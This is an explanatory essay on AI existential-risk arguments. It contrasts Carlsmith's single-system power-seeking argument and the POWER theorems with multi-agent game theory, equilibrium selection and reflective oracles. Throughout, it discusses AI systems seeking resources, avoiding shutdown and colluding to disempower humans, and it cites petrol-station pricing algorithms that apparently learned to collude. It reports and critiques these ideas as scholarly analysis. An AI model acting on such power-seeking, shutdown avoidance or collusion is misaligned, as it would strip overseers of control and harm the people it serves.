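# Existential-risk arguments about one AI system and about several: what conflicting objectives change

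## The argument from power-seeking and the number of agents it assumes

An existential risk is a risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, or through a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens, provided that future is far worse than the ones it displaced. One leading argument that artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk is that highly capable AI systems with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek power, including money, computing capacity, control of infrastructure and protection against shutdown, and that people could permanently lose control to them.

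Rival companies are more likely to build many AI systems, working for customers who disagree with one another, than to leave humanity facing a single system. Several systems might be safer than one, more dangerous, or dangerous in a different way, depending on which steps of the power-seeking argument require there to be only one.

### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it. The short labels for the premises come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument.

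1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
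3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
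6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability that all the argument's premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later, and called the estimate highly unstable.

### Where the other systems are

None of the six premises requires that only one AI system exists. They differ a good deal, though, in what they count.

The claims about possibility and incentives concern a type of system, so they would hold equally well if there were one such system or a million. The rivals in the discussion of incentives are humans, in firms and governments that deploy too early because a competitor might go first.

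The claim that alignment is difficult is about each AI system taken separately. Carlsmith counts a system as fully aligned if no physically possible input would make it misbehave because of its objectives. Under that definition, another AI system can matter only as a source of inputs, just as a user's request or an asteroid strike can. In a footnote, Carlsmith limits the report to aligning AI behaviour with the intentions of one designer or a set of designers, and sets aside the problem of many AI systems that serve many people, which the researcher Andrew Critch thinks should come first.

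The argument that bad objectives lead to power-seeking is also about one system. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources or survival, help to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many different agents will probably pursue them. Yet Carlsmith's own illustration involves two opposing teams of AI players, which OpenAI trained at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team got any reward for handling objects, but both learned to grab them. The hiders even locked away ramps, which they had no reason to touch except that the seekers would otherwise have used them to get past the hiders' defences.

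Carlsmith's wording becomes plural at the power-seeking premise, where "some" systems do the damage "collectively" and disempowerment comes about "in aggregate". He argues that this doesn't require a single AI to rule the world, since chimpanzees are powerless next to humans even though no single human or institution rules it now. The argument therefore moves from one system's incentives to the combined effect of many systems, which requires an assumption about how the systems affect each other. If their efforts add up, many small grabs for power can amount to a catastrophe that no single system caused. If the systems obstruct one another, the combined effect may be smaller, and if they join forces it may be larger. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might have others to contend or cooperate with, and that the dynamics could become complex, but he does not model them.

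A survey of the debate has the same gap. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software is easy to copy, so the number of capable AI systems could grow quickly. If these systems cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize a great deal of power. The argument depends heavily on that cooperation.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith explained why the one-system picture is so tempting. Much of the classic literature imagines a superintelligent AI that can take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system hardly needs to worry about failing, and if it has scruples about one route, it can take another. Even a slight preference for having power is then enough to motivate a takeover. Without that overwhelming advantage, the system's choice depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what the system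 would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is. Other AI systems can change all of these factors. They can also create new dangers by teaming up against humans or by acting separately at the same time.

### What counts as several agents

Counting programs is a poor way to count agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can easily duplicate a trained system and spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Whether those instances are one agent or many depends on what each is trying to bring about.

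Several agents can share one objective. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a group of agents producing a financial report that none of them could write alone. A coordinating agent sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends, and then combines the results. The power-seeking argument can be applied to these four programs as if they were one agent, much as a corporation is often treated as one, and Carlsmith's definition of an APS system explicitly includes systems made up of many smaller ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one base model may be less misaligned with one another than members of a human team would be. They also think that most alignment methods to date were designed for a single powerful AI, and that general capability might appear first in a network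 of agents.

Two copies of one model can have conflicting objectives if they work for different people, such as the buyer and the seller of a house. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric objectives from identical ones. Two agents that each aim to win the same prize have symmetric objectives and are rivals, while two agents that aim for their team to win have identical objectives. By the same reasoning, copies that each aimed at their own survival would compete for the same hardware.

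Systems from rival developers also differ in their training, but this does not necessarily make their objectives differ more. For example, two self-driving cars from different manufacturers have nearly the same objective when it comes to avoiding a collision with each other.

Safety researchers have begun to treat these situations as separate problems. For teams of agents that serve one user, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists concerns such as unsafe delegation and cascading failures. When agents act for users with different interests, the problems are strategic, and according to the same document, developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or adversarial agents.

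### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff measures how well an outcome serves that player's objective, which need not be selfish.

In this example, two AI systems, A and B, draw on a shared pool of computing capacity. A system cooperates if it keeps to an agreed share and defects if it takes more. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

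| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff it can get, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

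A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, a set of strategies s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is the payoff to player i and s₋ᵢ* stands for what all the others do. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one equilibrium: both defect and get 1 each.

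Both players would rather have 2 each. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such change is possible. Every outcome in this table except the equilibrium is on the frontier.

An analyst who assumed that B always cooperates would conclude that A should defect and will get 3. The analyst would be right that A should defect, but B has the same reasons to defect, so A gets 1.

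Some writers see an existential risk in this structure itself. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and others, describes firms that would all prefer a safer pesticide but dare not pay for it while competitors use a cheap one. AI could increase this pressure by finding pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, and it may do so while doing exactly what its owner asks. The page also notes that its authors know of no case bad enough to threaten humanity, and that AI could ease such traps, for instance by giving the parties to an arms race better information about who is ahead. As it stands, the argument shows that these pressures could plausibly make the world worse, but not that they could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.

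### From shared objectives to opposed ones

How much objectives conflict matters more than how many programs there are. To see why, let each agent's objective be its own payoff from the table plus w times the other's. At w = 1, both agents pursue the total payoff, so their objectives are identical. At w = 0, the game is the original dilemma. At w = −1, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the game is constant-sum, meaning that the payoffs always add up to the same number (here zero). For all values of w between −1 and 1, the game is mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

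| w | Both cooperate | A defects alone | Both defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | Cooperate |
| 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Defect |
| −1 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | Defect |

The number of agents and the moves open to them stay the same throughout. Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating yields 2 + 2w and defecting yields 3. Against a partner that defects, cooperating yields 3w and defecting yields 1 + w. In both cases defecting is better when w is below ½ and cooperating is better when it is above, though this threshold is particular to these payoffs. Agents can therefore defect without being enemies. At w = 0.4, where each agent gives the other's payoff 40 per cent of the weight of its own, both still defect and get 1.4 each, although mutual cooperation would give them 2.8 each. At the constant-sum end, mutual defection wastes nothing, because no outcome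 is better for both.

Hammond and colleagues expect the great majority of real interactions to fall between the two ends. AI agents that served their users faithfully would have the same mix of common and competing interests as those users.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways a group of agents can fail by how far the agents' objectives agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

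Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and both are Nash equilibria, but it is unsafe if drivers choose different sides. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

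Conflict, in the broad sense used here, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits are examples, as is the collapse of a fishing ground where each boat gained by taking a little more. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also counts, though neither side has attacked the other. Greater capability does not reliably prevent conflict and may make it worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side of the dispute.

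Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust prices to market conditions. Assad and colleagues found in a 2020 working paper that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. This evidence is indirect, but Hammond and colleagues take it as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. For the stations, high prices all round are the "2, 2" cell, an escape from the dilemma. Motorists pay those higher prices, but the table doesn't include their losses. Similarly, if AI systems cooperated to gain power over humans, humanity would bear the losses.

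## What the single-agent power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith's argument uses instrumental convergence to connect bad objectives to power-seeking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this thesis its best-known form in 2012. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares the means that serve many different goals to petrol, which almost all drivers sometimes need to stop for, wherever they are going.

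Bostrom argued for the thesis informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and most later theorems on the subject build on theirs.

### One agent and a fixed set of rules

The theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a single agent acting over time. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

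In the paper's running example, the agent starts at a fork with three actions. One shuts it down permanently. Another leads through an entrance into a left room with two spots, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to step back to L1. The third action leads through a different entrance into a right room, where the agent can stay at either of two spots, R1 and R2. The agent can't return to the fork from either room. The example has eight states, counting the fork, the two entrances and the shutdown state.

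Each policy produces a future, defined as the discounted number of visits to each state. F(s) is the set of futures the agent can bring about from state s. After shutdown there is only one future. From L1 there are two: stay put, or alternate between L1 and L2. From R1 there are three, because the agent can also move to R2 and stay there.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure in capitals:

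POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can earn from state s when its goal is R, and E averages over a chosen probability distribution of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a kind of average per step.

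Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

| State | Possible futures | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

After shutdown, the agent gets that one state's reward, which averages ½. At R1, it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two random draws averages ⅔. The average for L1 falls in between because the agent can get L2's reward only every other step.

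### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on the distribution of goals. An agent that wanted only to be in the shutdown state would have the most POWER there. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about most goals, using "most" in a specific sense. Shuffling one goal's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a family of goals. A comparison holds for most goals if, in every such family, at least as many goals agree with it as go against it. The same definition works for probability distributions over goals.

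For example, a goal that rewards a single state has eight versions, one for each state. Going left is optimal in three of them (when the agent wants the left entrance, L1 or L2), going right in three, and shutting down in only one. In the remaining version, the agent wants to be at the fork, where it already is, so its choice makes no difference.

So "most" can mean a tie. The right room's advantage comes from other families of goals, such as those that reward two states equally. If those states are L2 and R2, the agent should go right, because it can stay at R2 but not at L2. No other version of the goal favours left in a way that offsets this preference for right.

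### The two theorems

According to the first theorem, a state with more options has more POWER for most goals. More exactly, if F(s) contains a relabelled copy of F(s′), then for most goals s has at least as much POWER as s′, whatever the discount rate. (The copy can leave out futures that no goal would make uniquely best.)

The proof relies on the right room containing a copy of the left room, with R1 in place of L1 and R2 in place of L2. If a goal makes L1 worth more than R1, swapping L1's reward with R1's and L2's with R2's produces a goal that makes R1 worth more than L1. No two goals become the same goal after the swap, so the goals that favour L1 cannot outnumber those that favour R1.

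The second theorem applies the same reasoning to actions. If the futures that follow action a contain a relabelled copy of those that follow action a′, and the agent can enter either set of futures only by taking the matching action, then a is optimal for most goals. It also leads to more POWER for most goals if a′ does not lead back to where the agent started. In the example, going right tends to be optimal compared with going left.

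Showing that an action is optimal takes a separate proof, because the most powerful state is sometimes out of the way. In another small environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with POWER ¾ and another to a state with POWER ⅔. But the second action is optimal with probability ⅔ and the first with probability ⅓, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

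Turner and colleagues prove a narrower result about shutdown than many summaries suggest. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, so states they only pass through don't count. Shutdown is then one of several places to end up, and for most goals ending up elsewhere is optimal. Thorstad's restatement, which ranks right over left and left over shutdown at every discount rate, is too strong. A counterexample is a goal that penalises one of the eight states and is indifferent among the rest. With discounting, there are two versions of this goal for which shutdown is optimal and going left is not, those that penalise the left entrance or L1. The reverse is true for only one version, which penalises shutdown.

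### Where the other agents are

The theorems model only one agent. Anything else that acts, including a person who could switch the agent off, is part of the rule T. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but vary the player's goal, and conclude that average-reward agents tend to avoid dying immediately, because staying alive leaves thousands of other places to end up. The ghosts chase the player in the same way whatever its goal is. The proof depends on this because it changes the goal while keeping T fixed. If a rival worked out the agent's goal and responded to it, changing the goal would also change T.

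Other agents appear only in the paper's discussion, where Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they are extrapolating and do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, fills this gap with an informal argument that agents with the wrong objectives will compete with people because resources are limited. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the world that the theorems don't establish. Although the theorems concern a single agent, both disasters that Turner imagines at the start of the thesis involve many AI systems. In one, thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and money until nobody can remove them. In the other, highly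 capable agents collude to take resources from humans.

### When power cannot rank the options

An MDP assumes that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) drops this assumption. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome, and it can value the outcomes in any way. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

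Some of the results support Bostrom. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first is better in every direction, as a position with much more money or computing capacity might be, almost every agent will choose it and will give something up or take some risk to reach it.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. An agent with one terrible outcome and three perfect ones prefers the first ability, which guarantees a perfect outcome instead of giving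 a ⅚ chance of one. An agent with one perfect outcome and three worthless ones prefers the second, which gives a ½ chance of the perfect outcome instead of ⅓. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will choose unless something is known about their goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little about agents in a "complex multipolar world", where even the strongest cannot hope for such power, and where pursuing power is risky and requires giving up other things.

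That exception is much harder to meet when an agent has rivals with conflicting objectives. If A can guarantee an outcome whatever B does, B cannot guarantee its opposite, so the two cannot both have absolute power. This depends on the conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, which gives every one of them absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, and an agent that seeks it is to some extent trying to disempower the others.

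Rivals therefore weaken the argument by making overwhelming power less attainable, so the thesis predicts less about whether an agent will seek it. But they also strengthen the argument, because an agent that does seek power is more likely to do so at someone else's expense. Even with several systems, one may be far enough ahead of the others to gain near-absolute power.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

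Thorstad distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

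The argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

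Thorstad's first objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it wouldn't give the system a reason to try. A system with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include helping humanity or saving the whales.

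Another objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and by the theorem's logic most goals favour going in. Perhaps, then, engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or perhaps a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, but then we can't infer much about shutdown from counting states either. The objection is a good one because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, which the theorem does not settle.

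Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from relabelled goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the left room at 2 and the right room at 1 will shut itself down. Most relabelled versions of this goal would have it do something else, but the agent acts on the goal it has. The other versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and a slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have reversed that preference. Turner and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that designers try to specify good rewards, so some relabelled goals are likelier than others.

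### Whether removing humans leaves more options

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, though, she is biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends once she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

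This isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. If she commits to a whole plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

This bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people. Other thinking agents tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without humans might hold fewer choices for her. But humans might shut her down, which would leave her with none. Gallow finds a second bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. This may count against trying to eliminate humanity, since the outcome could depend heavily on how people responded. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow said that the first bias favours power-seeking plans because they are more numerous,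 while the second counts against them because they are less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

### What a defender can reply

Real AI systems are not optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to any decision procedure that is "retargetable". Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if, for every setting that does not lead it to seek power, several others do. Developers want systems they can point at many different tasks, so useful training methods are often retargetable. Turner adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

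Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer Thorstad's doubt about relabelled goals. They consider an agent in a new situation that can either accept shutdown or go to a state that it can keep revisiting. If its goal makes shutdown optimal, shutdown must carry the higher reward, because the agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent avoids shutdown. If the agent met neither state in training, its behaviour in training fits both goals equally well. This shows that training may fail to rule out the dangerous goal, but not that training is equally likely to produce it. Thorstad would reply that capable systems learn more from their training than this argument assumes.

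Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because they differ on what counts as an outcome. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent at least as much power as death, because a surviving agent can get roughly the same result by doing nothing. In Gallow's model, being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and an agent with random desires might prefer either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the dispute by setting random goals aside. If a goal takes a certain amount of time to achieve, an agent shut down before then does worse by that goal, whatever most other goals would favour. This argument covers many of the tasks that people would want an AI agent to carry out, though not every possible goal.

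A defender can also point out that concern does not require certainty. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to try to gain power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

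## Why results about one agent's best choice do not carry over to games

POWER averages the most reward an agent could earn under different goals, and a lone agent in an MDP always has such a maximum. The agent may have several optimal policies, but they all earn the same reward. In a game, an agent's reward also depends on what the other agents do, and their choices depend on what they expect it to do.

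### Several equilibria with different payoffs

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives on | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B is going to swerve, A should drive on and get 4 instead of 3. If B is going to drive on, A should swerve and get 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't.

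In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose B swerves with probability p. A then averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p by swerving and 4p by driving on. When p = 2/3, these are equal and A has no reason to prefer either choice. The same holds for B if A swerves with probability 2/3. Each driver gets 8/3 on average, and they crash one time in nine.

A rational driver in A's position might therefore get 4, 8/3 or 2. The POWER formula requires a single number, but the rules of the game don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach. Economists call this problem equilibrium selection. The drivers face it as well as the analyst, because if each expects the equilibrium that favours it, both drive on and get nothing. A traffic rule or a shared history might determine the equilibrium, but a table of options and payoffs includes neither.

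This problem arises in mixed-motive games such as chicken, where both drivers want to avoid a crash. It does not arise in a two-player constant-sum game, because John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

### When an extra option does harm

A lone agent can't lose by gaining an option, because it can ignore any option it doesn't want. Mathematically, the maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over a subset of it. This fact underlies the theorem that, for most goals, states with more options have more POWER.

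In chicken, a driver can gain by giving up an option. Suppose A locks its steering wheel straight ahead and B sees this. B can get 2 by swerving or 0 by driving on, so B swerves and A gets 4, compared with 8/3 in the random equilibrium. This works only if B sees the locked wheel in time. If both drivers lock their wheels at once, they crash. The gain also depends on which option A gives up. If A could only swerve, B would drive on and A would get 2.

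A might have got 4 without locking the wheel if the players had settled on A's favourite equilibrium. But an extra option can hurt the player who gains it even when equilibrium selection plays no part. Suppose A asks B for a loan of computing capacity, and A's software always returns what it borrows. Without the loan, each gets 1. With it, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so B lends. Now suppose A gains the option to keep the capacity, which would give A 4 and B nothing. A would keep it, so B refuses to lend, and A gets 1 in every equilibrium. The new option lowers A's payoff from 3 to 1, even though A never gets to use it.

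These examples don't show that agents in games avoid power. More money or computing capacity may well help an agent in most games it is likely to play. But that claim needs an argument about how the other players will respond, which a count of options can't supply. (Whether AI systems could really bind themselves as A does with the steering wheel is a separate question.)

### Environments that change as others learn

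The rule T in an MDP is fixed. If a second agent, B, also acts, A in effect faces the rule

T_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

Here π_B(b | s) is the probability that B takes action b in state s, and the sum runs over all of B's actions. T_A changes whenever B changes its policy, even though the game's rule T stays fixed.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose B has been choosing heads 70 per cent of the time. A learns from past rounds that heads wins 70 per cent of the time and starts always choosing heads. B is learning too, so it switches to tails, and heads now never wins for A. A's estimate was correct when A made it, but acting on it led B to change its play, which made the estimate wrong.

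Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this kind of learning retrospective, because the agent repeats whatever worked in the past. They argue that agents in a changing world need to learn from predictions of the future instead. Language models are first trained to predict, but developers who then train them by reinforcement learning typically use the predictor only as a starting point for the policy, so the agent doesn't use it to forecast how others will change.

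Some learning algorithms estimate how an agent's actions will affect what the other agents learn. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that these algorithms often assume the other agents aren't doing the same. That assumption is false when every agent uses such an algorithm.

### The grain-of-truth problem

A lone agent can use Bayesian learning to predict an unknown environment. It starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a probability above zero, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. This works even when the environment keeps changing, because a hypothesis can describe the changes.

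In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to repeated games. They proved that players will eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if they give some probability, however small, to one another's actual strategies, a condition they called a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on what it believes about the other. Suppose A has a list of strategies that B might follow, and B has a similar list for A. A's best response to its beliefs may not be on B's list. If B adds it, B's beliefs change, and B's best response may change to one that isn't on A's list. If A adds that, A's best response may change again. The cycle ends only if the lists already contain each player's best responses to beliefs about those same lists.

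*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, which uses a list of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round, or until someone else defects, and then defects permanently. A player who strongly expects its partner to defect in round 10 might do best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. The example works, but the list leaves out almost everything a real opponent might do. A list of all possible strategies wouldn't help either, because there are too many for a player to give each one a probability above zero.

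More computing power doesn't always let two players predict each other and both choose the best response. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a game of matching pennies between two players who have unlimited computing power and can read each other's source code. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Neither program uses chance, so each player's choice is fixed. Suppose A is going to choose heads. B predicts this and chooses tails. But A predicts B's choice and also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, each ends up simulating a simulation of itself, and neither ever finishes.

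Other researchers proved that broad solutions of certain kinds are impossible. John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games, including matching pennies, no list of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- the players learn to predict one another;
- the list still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions;
- for every strategy that uses chance, the list has a similar one that doesn't;
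- every player has a nearly best response on the list.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. In matching pennies, a rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If a small random amount is added to each payoff, an exact tie almost never happens. The players then stop randomising, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they have predicted.

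### How reflective oracles break the loop

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano devised one for questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

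The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make the program output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

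Players of matching pennies who consult such an oracle each choose heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who use a reflective oracle to find their best actions in a one-off game always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. In chicken, one oracle leads A to drive on and B to swerve, another leads them to do the reverse, and a third leads each driver to swerve with probability 2/3. The oracle makes the players' predictions consistent, but it doesn't solve the problem of equilibrium selection, because the equilibrium they play depends on which oracle they have.

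*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) extended the method to agents that learn over time, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and completed the result. Their list contains every strategy a computer program could follow, together with the best responses to beliefs about the list. It avoids Nachbar's result because some of its strategies randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy on the list can imitate. It avoids Foster and Young's result because the list is too small to allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can produce the exact ties players need to randomise.

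Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know. If the players don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they need to explore more. They can do this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player is doing nearly as well as it could against the others then approaches 1.

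A computer could approximate these strategies more and more closely, but it could never calculate how close its approximation was. The theorems also don't establish which equilibrium the players will approach.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles in a framework called MUPI. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as separate from it. A MUPI agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The framework keeps the agents' predictions of one another consistent by using either a reflective oracle or a new device with a similar function, the reflective universal inductor.

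The difference matters when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy, and both know this. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Under causal decision theory, the usual approach, the agent should defect because its choice can't cause the copy to do anything. MUPI agents follow evidential decision theory, which also takes into account what an action reveals. Such an agent can infer that its copy is making the same choice, so it expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates.

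Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning suits an agent that is part of the world it models, because its predictions would be worse if it ignored the evidence from its own choices.

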